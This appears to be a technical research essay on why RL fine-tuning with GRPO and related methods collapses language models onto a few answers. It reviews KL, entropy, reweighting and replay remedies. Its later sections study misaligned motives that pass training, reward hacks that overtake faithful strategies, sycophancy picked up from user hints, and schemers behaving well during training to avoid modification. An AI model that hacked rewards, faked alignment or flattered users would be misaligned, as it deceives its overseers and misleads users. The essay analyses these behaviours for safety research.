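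Since the threshold falls as p rises, a penalty could start strong and then weaken. Dymetman has some evidence for this in a toy model that writes strings of three symbols. A string is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible strings are correct. Training with a small β collapsed onto very few strings, even when the model could represent the optimum. The training followed the exact gradient, so sampling noise can't have caused the collapse. Starting the small-β training from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced it.

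Dymetman argues instead that collapse under weak penalties happens mainly because a language model often can't represent the optimal policy but can easily learn to repeat one correct answer. In his main experiment, the model had to choose the third symbol based only on the second, so it couldn't check the third against the first. It put 97% of its probability on the three strings 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

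The restriction explains why most of the other correct strings disappeared, but not why 111 and 222 did. A model that always copies the previous symbol is always correct, and it can divide its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in any proportion. A suitable mixture is also closer to the base model than 000 alone, so it scores higher on the penalised objective. The last step of the collapse must therefore come from the path the gradient updates took, as expected under the amplification account.

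### Changing the target

Even a penalty that works perfectly preserves an imbalance in the starting model, such as the earlier 100 to 1 ratio between two correct outputs. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whatever algorithm optimises it. They rescale the rewards so that the optimal policy gives substantial probability to every high-reward region, and report better diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules.

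The formula for the optimum shows that adding β·log(1/starting probability) to each correct output's reward would cancel the starting ratios and make the correct outputs equally likely in the target. In the example, with β = 0.05, the rarer output would get a reward 0.23 higher than the common one. But even with this target, the rarer output's logit would still move slowly under ordinary policy gradients.

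*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes penalizing changes in the shares of the correct outputs while leaving wrong outputs unconstrained. The policy can then abandon wrong outputs without penalty, which removes the main conflict with accuracy and makes a strong penalty practical. A weak penalty would still fail to counter amplification early in training.

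Another approach keeps the filtered starting policy as the target but changes the measure of distance to it. The usual objective minimises the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises putting probability on outputs the target excludes, but penalises missing outputs the target includes less heavily. The forward KL divergence penalises the first error less and the second more. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1.

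Their method multiplies the push on a sampled correct output by

(target probability / current probability)^(1 − α),

which is larger for outputs that have become too rare. For two correct outputs that the base model makes equally likely, the average change in a small gap is then proportional to

(α − p) · g.

The gap shrinks whenever p, the share of answers that are correct, is above α. It therefore always shrinks with forward KL (α = 0), while near reverse KL (α close to 1) it widens until almost every answer is correct. This fits Kruszewski and colleagues' results on proofs in Lean, where low values of α gave the best pass@256 of all the methods compared, and high values gave the best pass@1.

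*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also argues for alternatives to reverse KL. Li and colleagues included its method, DPH-RL, in their comparison on two small Qwen models. DPH-RL produced more varied equations than GRPO, but its average pass@8 was 0.3 points lower on one model and 2.1 points lower on the other.

### Why an entropy bonus also feeds wrong outputs

An entropy bonus of strength τ rewards the policy for spreading its probability over all outputs. The optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), so correct outputs are equally likely, whatever their starting ratios. But each wrong output also keeps exp(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one.

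With 3 correct outputs and 17 wrong ones, a bonus of τ = 0.2 leaves 3.7% of the probability on wrong outputs, and τ = 0.5 leaves 43%. A language model has far more possible wrong outputs. If there were a million for each correct one, even τ = 0.1 would leave 98% of the probability on wrong outputs.

Lochab and colleagues state a theorem that with a small enough bonus, the optimal policy gives wrong outputs zero probability. The formula above contradicts this. Their proof assumes that moving a small probability ε onto a wrong output raises entropy by at most a multiple of ε. The increase is about ε·log(1/ε), which is much larger than ε when ε is small enough, so putting a small enough probability on wrong outputs always adds more through the bonus than it loses in reward.

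The paper is right about the bonus's effect in practice. In its toy runs, wrong outputs received more probability as the bonus grew. When every output in a group is correct, only the bonus moves the policy, and some of that movement is towards wrong outputs.

A small bonus avoids most of this harm but is too weak to stop amplification. For a policy that starts with equal logits, the bonus has the same early threshold as the KL penalty, so holding a tie at p = 0.5 would take a bonus of about 1. Lochab and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.0005 to 0.005 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the best raised average pass@64 by only 0.19 points over GRPO. On their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a bonus raised average pass@64 by about 2 points.

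Applying the bonus only to correct samples does not guarantee accuracy either. Li and colleagues tested R1-Zero-Div, which adds an entropy term only for samples with a positive advantage. On their 1.5-billion-parameter model, its pass@1 was slightly above GRPO's. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it produced the most varied equations of any method, but its pass@1 was 5.3%, compared with 24.8% for GRPO.

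### Reweighting the correct outputs

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, rewards an even split among correct outputs only. Its objective is

log p − τ · KL(even split ‖ current shares).

The first term raises the correct mass, and the second is zero only when all correct outputs have equal shares. The method then gives each correct sample a weight

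w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/π_i) / (sum of 1/π over the n correct samples)

and multiplies the total GRPO push on correct samples, nA⁺, by that weight. The weights add up to 1, so UCPO redistributes the total push without changing it. Lochab and colleagues used τ = 0.2.

For example, suppose y₁ and y₂ have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and a group contains three copies of y₁ and one of y₂. GRPO gives y₁ 75% of the total push. Inverse-probability weights alone would give it 67%, so UCPO with τ = 0.2 gives it 73%.

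Lochab and colleagues describe this as counteracting the feedback that causes collapse. Whether it reverses the feedback depends on a detail of the implementation. The exact gradient of the UCPO objective changes the gap by

η(1 − τ − p)(q₁ − q₂).

With τ = 0.2, this narrows the gap once p is above 0.8. The −p comes from the softmax, because raising some outputs' log-probabilities lowers every logit in proportion to its output's probability. But in the implemented update, the wrong samples keep their negative advantages and all the advantages still sum to zero, which cancels that effect. In large groups, what remains is

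η(1 − τ)√(p(1 − p))(q₁ − q₂).

**This is the rate at which GRPO widens the gap, multiplied by 1 − τ.** With τ = 0.2, the gap still grows, but at 80% of GRPO's rate. In the running example, a small gap would grow about 24-fold instead of 53-fold as accuracy rises from 15% to 95%. The weights have less effect in small groups. For two nearly tied outputs and n correct samples, the factor is 1 − τ(1 − 1/n), or 0.85 when n is 4, and a lone correct sample is not reweighted.

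The missing force matters most when every sample in a group is correct. The exact gradient would then favour the rarer output, but GRPO's A⁺ is zero, so UCPO's update is zero too. Subtracting the average weight from each weight, and applying the result to all-correct groups too, would move the outputs' shares back toward equality.

The toy results look better than this derivation allows. Lochab and colleagues report that UCPO kept the three correct outputs close to an even split, with almost nothing on wrong outputs, even though the starting shares were uneven. An update that only slows the widening of gaps between shares can't make uneven shares nearly equal. The toy runs may have followed the exact gradient instead.

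In language models, UCPO improved average pass@64 on all three models, with little change in pass@1 on two of them.

| Model | GRPO pass@1 | UCPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | UCPO pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

These averages weight five benchmarks equally, and the two AIME competitions have only 30 problems each, so a single AIME problem moves the average by 0.7 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, solving six more AIME problems accounts for 4.0 of the 4.8 points. UCPO's lead over the best competing method is also small, between 0.2 and 0.8 points. The variety of equations in correct solutions is more direct evidence. The fraction of expressions that other correct solutions to the same problem don't share rose from 0.182 under GRPO to 0.215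 under UCPO.

The gains may not come from equalising strategies. The weight formula uses the probability of each sampled text, and two texts can differ in probability by a factor of thousands. The inverse-probability part of the weight then goes almost entirely to the least likely correct text in the group, which may be an unusual or longer version of the common strategy. If texts from every strategy are equally likely to be the rarest, this weighting does not equalise the strategies.

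Sinha and colleagues go further by dividing each sample's reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. Take the group of eight from the first worked example, with y₁ twice, y₂ once and five wrong outputs. Each copy of y₁ now earns 4, y₂ earns 8, and the group mean is 2. Before GRPO rescales the advantages, y₁ gets a total push of 4 and y₂ gets 6, whereas ordinary GRPO pushes y₁ twice as hard as y₂. In the noise-free version with m correct outputs, the gap changes at the rate

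−m(π₁ − π₂),

so the rarer output always catches up. The advantages also remain nonzero in an all-correct group if the counts are unequal.

In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The modified version found all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two outputs are the same outcome, which is easy for grid positions but harder for mathematical arguments.

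### A finite amount of updating

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023), Turner and Einhorn argued that ordinary policy gradient methods can raise an action's logit without limit by rewarding it repeatedly. They made an early proposal to replace the usual baseline, the policy's expected reward, with the predicted reward of the action taken. Once the model predicts an action's reward correctly, taking that action causes no further update.

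In the simplest example, one word earns a reward of 1 and another earns 0.5. Ordinary training keeps making the first word more likely. Under the new rule, each word's logit rises by a total equal to its reward, and the probabilities settle at 62% and 38%. Two equally rewarded outputs would get the same total increase however often the model sampled each, so the final gap between their logits would equal the starting gap.

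The final policy is proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward), which is also the optimum of a KL penalty with β = 1, so the same conflict with accuracy arises. In the running example, accuracy would rise only from 15% to 32%. Multiplying the rewards by 5 would raise it to 96%, but the first output to be rewarded could then become about 150 times as likely as an equally good output that had not yet been rewarded. The second output would eventually get the same increase, but only after enough further samples.

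The experiments were small. Einhorn trained a three-layer transformer to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. PPO, an ordinary method, learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperation and defection. The new rule produced mixed strategies, but they varied between trials and may have been drifting towards random play. An attempt to compare the methods on text adventure games failed because the language models didn't learn to play. Turner later thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had first believed, though he stood by the analysis under its assumptions.

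### Replaying stored solutions

The methods described so far can do little to preserve an output that training almost never samples. Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), from Li and colleagues, stores solutions before training starts. The base model writes 128 solutions for each of 7,500 training problems. TAR discards the wrong ones and keeps up to three that are far apart in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. This produced at least one stored solution for 80% of the problems with the smaller of the two models tested, and for 87% with the larger.

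During GRPO training, TAR compares the current model's log-probability for each stored solution with the base model's. If the average log-probability per token has fallen by b, the solution gets a replay weight of 1 − exp(−b); otherwise its weight is zero. The model then trains to imitate the solution, mainly on the tokens that have become less likely, and doesn't have to sample it again first.

TAR sets a floor under each solution's probability but doesn't keep solutions equally likely. In the toy policy, suppose p rises from 0.15 to 0.95 while y₃'s probability stays at 0.05. y₃'s share of p falls from 33% to 5%, but TAR would do nothing, because y₃ is no less likely than it was at the start. So one solution can still take most of the gains from training.

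| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Equation diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 20.9% | 44.2% | 0.513 |
| 0.5B, GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% | 0.442 |
| 0.5B, TAR | 24.9% | 46.9% | 0.484 |
| 1.5B, before training | 36.7% | 59.9% | 0.482 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 0.401 |
| 1.5B, TAR | 41.2% | 61.1% | 0.435 |

TAR avoided 59% of GRPO's loss in equation diversity on the smaller model and 41% on the larger one. The gains in pass@8 are less certain because they are averages over six benchmarks, one of which, AMC23, has only 40 problems. Solving three more AMC23 problems accounts for 1.25 of the 1.5 points gained on the smaller model, and solving two more accounts for nearly all of the 0.9 points gained on the larger one.

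The clearest result is that models trained with GRPO forgot many of the base model's correct solutions, while those trained with TAR forgot only 0–4%. Li and colleagues counted a solution as forgotten if training had made its whole text at least ten times less likely. TAR's low rate also held for solutions it had never stored and for problems outside the training set. Replay on one problem thus helped preserve solutions to others, presumably because all problems share the same weights.

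The gate on replay, which limits it to stored solutions that have become less likely, also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained the larger model without the gate, equation diversity rose to 0.476, but pass@1 fell from 41.2% to 38.5%. The model kept more of its variety because it learned less and stayed close to its starting policy.

TAR can't restore a strategy that is missing from its memory. Its success also doesn't show why solutions disappear without it, because TAR helps a stored solution in the same way whether amplification, random drift or training on other problems made it rare.

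## When the equally rewarded alternatives are motives or habits

Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. They care about ties because the tied alternatives can be motives, such as wanting to help the user or wanting a high score. Researchers can then tell from the model's behavior which motive won only in situations where the two lead to different actions.

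*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motive" for high-level features inside a model that lie between its input and the features that select words, which need not involve feelings. The post argues that exploration matters because the reward can evaluate only the motives that come up in training.

### Three patterns with one training curve

Geodesic built a small model of this situation with two actions, completing a task and failing it, and three patterns of thought. The ineffective pattern usually fails. The aligned pattern usually succeeds, in training and elsewhere. The misaligned pattern acts exactly like the aligned one in training but usually fails elsewhere. The policy is a mixture of the three,

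P(action) = Σ w_k · P(action | pattern k),

and the weights w_k come from a softmax with one logit per pattern. A pattern's expected reward is its success rate in training, so the earlier equations apply with patterns in place of outputs.

Suppose the ineffective pattern succeeds 10% of the time and starts with 90% of the weight. The aligned pattern succeeds 90% of the time everywhere, while the misaligned one succeeds 90% of the time in training but 10% elsewhere. The table shows the result of following the exact gradient until the ineffective pattern's weight falls to 1%.

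| Starting weights (aligned, misaligned) | Success in training | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, 4% | 18% → 89% | 15% → 83% |
| 5%, 5% | 18% → 89% | 14% → 50% |
| 4%, 6% | 18% → 89% | 13% → 16% |

Geodesic's own simulation showed the same pattern. Of its three runs, only the one that started with more aligned weight than misaligned weight behaved well outside training.

That simulation followed the exact gradient, so chance played no part in it. Adding sampling noise would not necessarily change the winner, because the update sees only the response. For a response y with advantage A, the logit of pattern k changes by

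η · A · w_k · (P(y | pattern k)/P(y) − 1).

The aligned and misaligned patterns give each training response the same probability. If their weights are equal, each sample therefore moves both logits by the same amount, so chance can't separate them. If one has more weight, noise changes how fast the gap grows, but with small steps it can't reverse their order.

Chance in sampling can favour one of two motives only if they leave some trace in the sampled text. A motive that the model writes down in its reasoning behaves like an ordinary output, and it can win if it happens to appear more often in early rewarded samples. If the motives leave no trace, which one wins depends on the starting policy, unless shared weights or training on other tasks favour one of them.

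### A reward hack that pays slightly more

Geodesic also simulated a choice between two strategies with unequal rewards. The faithful strategy tries to do the task and succeeds 80% of the time, so it earns 0.8 on average. The hack always gets the reward without doing the task, so it earns 1.

Under the exact gradient, the policy learns the hack if the two strategies start out equally likely, but it learns the faithful strategy first if the hack starts out rare enough. Suppose the faithful strategy has probability 0.08 and earns 0.8, the hack has probability 0.02 and earns 1, and everything else earns nothing. The average reward is then 0.084. The faithful strategy's logit rises at a rate of 0.08 × (0.8 − 0.084) = 0.057, and the hack's rises at 0.02 × (1 − 0.084) = 0.018.

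This order doesn't last, since a rare output with a higher reward eventually overtakes a common one. If only the two strategies remain and the hack has probability h, the hack's log-odds grow by 0.4ηh(1 − h) per update. With η = 0.1, the hack takes about 330 updates to reach half of all responses if it starts at 10%, 2,700 if it starts at 1%, and 25,000 if it starts at 0.1%, so a low starting probability delays the hack but doesn't stop it from overtaking the faithful strategy.

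Sampling makes the protection less reliable. Geodesic ran the simulation with small groups and large steps from four starting points. Some runs learned the hack even though the exact gradient led to the faithful strategy from the same starting point, because they sampled the hack early by chance. In the example above, 15% of groups of eight contain at least one hack, and if the other seven responses all fail, the hack gets all the credit. The earlier formula for an underdog's chance would underestimate this risk because it assumes equal rewards.

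Geodesic stresses that these are toy models and "definitely aren't proof" that language models behave this way.

### Language models built from known policies

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the mixture idea in language models whose component policies they had chosen. They wrote example answers to multiple-choice science questions for two characters, Alice and Bob. Each question was labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, which shows which policy is active. After supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of both characters' answers, Gemma 3 1B answered as each about half the time.

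They then trained the model with GRPO on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Over five seeds, Alice's probability rose to nearly 1. The underlying questions were the same in A and B, but average accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. Training on B instead selected Bob. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 46% to 92% on A and falling from 44% to zero on B.

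Reward determines the winner here, and there is no tie, because Bob refuses the A questions and earns nothing on them. The same is true of a larger version with six labels and twenty policies, each of which answers questions with three of the labels. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answers all three kinds. Training on A alone would have left ten policies tied.

A third experiment does contain a tie. Its labels are years, and its three policies are to answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The example answers came from these policies in the proportions 80%, 15% and 5%. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on 2025 questions, the 2025 and 2026 policies earned the same reward. If the ratio between them had stayed at 3 to 1, the 2025 policy's share could not have exceeded 75%. It reached 81%, so the ratio had widened to at least 4.3 to 1.

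Amplification predicts a widening like this. In a softmax over the three policies, the exact gradient would leave about 12% on the 2024 policy and 7% on the 2026 policy when the 2025 policy reached 81%. The evidence is modest, though, because fine-tuning may not have reproduced the 3 to 1 ratio exactly. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy to 96%, but the model still refused every 2027 question.

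A policy can win without the model naming it. In another version, Gemma-4-E4B learned to answer B questions when it reasoned in Chinese and A questions when it reasoned in English. Training rewarded only correct answers to B questions. The share of Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% on B and from 40% to 95% on A, where it led the model to refuse. Accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%. A habit can thus spread to prompts where it hurts performance, even when the reward doesn't directly score it.

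The way a model generates text can also exaggerate a small lead. Alice's probability roughly doubled in the first experiment, but accuracy on A did not. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their accuracy tests, which magnified small imbalances between the characters by always taking the most probable next word. In preliminary tests with ordinary random sampling, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%. If two motives were split 55 to 45 on every prompt, a model that always took the most probable option could show the first one every time.

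### When a habit rises with the reward

A trait that the reward ignores can also spread because it tends to occur in rewarded outputs. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let s be an output's trait score, and let ω be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

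change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s + average of ω × (change in s).

The covariance is called the selection term. The other term, which covers changes in the score of a given output, is zero for any trait that can be read from the text, since a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

In the first worked GRPO update, the group contained y₁ twice and y₂ once, and their probabilities rose from 0.0500 to 0.0645 and 0.0567, respectively. A trait found only in y₁ therefore rose by 0.0145, and a trait found only in y₂ by 0.0067. The difference between these increases is due entirely to chance, but the equation counts both increases entirely as selection because ω measures only how the probabilities changed, whatever the cause.

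Chance can also make a trait more or less common when the trait is unrelated to reward. Suppose a habit appears in half of correct responses and half of wrong ones, and a single shared parameter sets its log-odds. In a group with four correct and four wrong responses, the habit might appear in three of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. With η = 0.1, its log-odds then rise by (0.1/8) × (3 − 1) = 0.025. The habit is equally common among correct and wrong responses in only 27% of such groups, and the other 73% raise or lower its log-odds.

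If a fraction T of responses have the habit, the standard deviation of the push from a mixed group is η√(T(1 − T)/K), however many of its responses are correct. Here that is 0.018, and averaging over 64 prompts that share the habit reduces it to 0.002. The pushes average zero, and a habit that is equally common in right and wrong answers gains no reward advantage by spreading, so it drifts neutrally. When two motives are tied, however, one's lead can grow because both do better than some alternative.

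Soubki and colleagues studied systematic correlation and did not isolate this chance effect. Their toy policy chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action has a fixed hidden quality that sets its probability of being rewarded. Each action also has a yes-or-no trait that depends partly on this quality, with strength γ, and partly on independent noise. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when γ was positive and less common when γ was negative, although the reward never depended directly on the trait.

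Averaging over five seeds hides most chance movement in the plotted curves. Single runs would also show little of it, because each prompt has its own logits and chance movements largely average out across prompts. If luck alone picked one winning action per prompt and half the actions had the trait, the trait's overall frequency would typically vary by only about two percentage points between runs. The Price equation necessarily reproduced the curves exactly, since in this setting the covariance equals the change in the trait by definition.

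### Copying a hint

The seeds differed much more in a test of sycophancy in a language model. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured sycophancy by changing which wrong option the user suggested and checking whether the model's answers followed. Each condition had three seeds and 100 updates.

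| Correct suggestions in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| no suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

This is one of the clearer cases of otherwise identical training leaving a language model with different habits. The seeds changed the questions and suggestions as well as the sampled answers, so sampling noise is not the only possible cause. Copying and calculating were also not equally good. The models trained without suggestions reached 99% accuracy, while a model that always copied would be right only as often as the suggestions were.

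GRPO can still keep a model in the worse habit. If all eight responses to a question copy the suggestion, they are either all right or all wrong, so the group produces no update. The model can learn to calculate only when a group includes a response that doesn't copy the suggestion, which is rare.

Averaged over seeds, the cumulative Price estimate matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 in every condition. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting, not forecasting. It requires the model from both before and after each update, so it can't be used to predict which seeds will learn to copy.

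They also tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B while training it on school mathematics problems. Features that initially correlated positively with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively generally became less active. Five control features with almost no correlation ended close to where they began, after some temporary changes.

This is roughly the expected result if chance effects are small in short runs. Each update used 256 responses, so a feature unrelated to reward would typically have a chance correlation with reward of about 0.06, in a random direction each time. Over five updates, these correlations would partly cancel and add up to about 0.14, compared with 1.25 for a steady correlation of 0.25, which is typical of the positive features.

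### Sixty seeds and sixty personalities

Chance can have a larger effect when the model also sets the reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran GRPO 60 times from the same Qwen3.5-2B model, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. In half the runs, it was asked what reward it wanted to give itself, and in the other half, it was asked to grade its response. The trained models had very different personalities. For example, one spoke like a party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and a third produced strings of hyphenated words.

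The starting model and prompts were held fixed, so the differences within each half must have come largely from sampling. But unlike a fixed checker, the model can give different rewards as its personality changes, so an early accident can alter what later training selects. Zhong calls the work a toy project and notes that many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to have feelings hard to interpret.

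### Why motives may not stay tied

An exact tie between motives may be uncommon, because a motive can affect reward indirectly. Geodesic gives the example of a model that behaves well during training to avoid being changed. If it occasionally defects and loses reward, training will favour a sincere motive that never leads to defection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that a scheming model needs extra reasoning about when good behaviour serves its long-term goal. If training never exercises that reasoning, the model may lose it and simply seek whatever training rewards.

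Practice can also break a tie, because the strategy that a model uses more often may improve faster. The toy model in *Physics of RL* applies this to responses that reason about the reward and responses that don't. It gives each kind its own success rate and assumes that practice with one doesn't help the other. If both motives rely on the same programming skill, practice with either would help both, and the tie could last longer.

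The same toy model suggests that training on more varied environments favors reward-seeking. A habit of checking what the grader rewards can help in many environments, while a trick specific to one environment helps only there. If the habit starts out rare, training on more environments can make up for that, provided the habit improves performance and carries over well between environments.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to measure such pressures. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Such a pressure acts in the same direction in every run, so it would make the winning motive depend less on the seed.

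Evidence that training favours reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning more often did what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this result on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The two models differ in their starting policies and training tasks, so comparing them can't show whether chance contributed to the different results.
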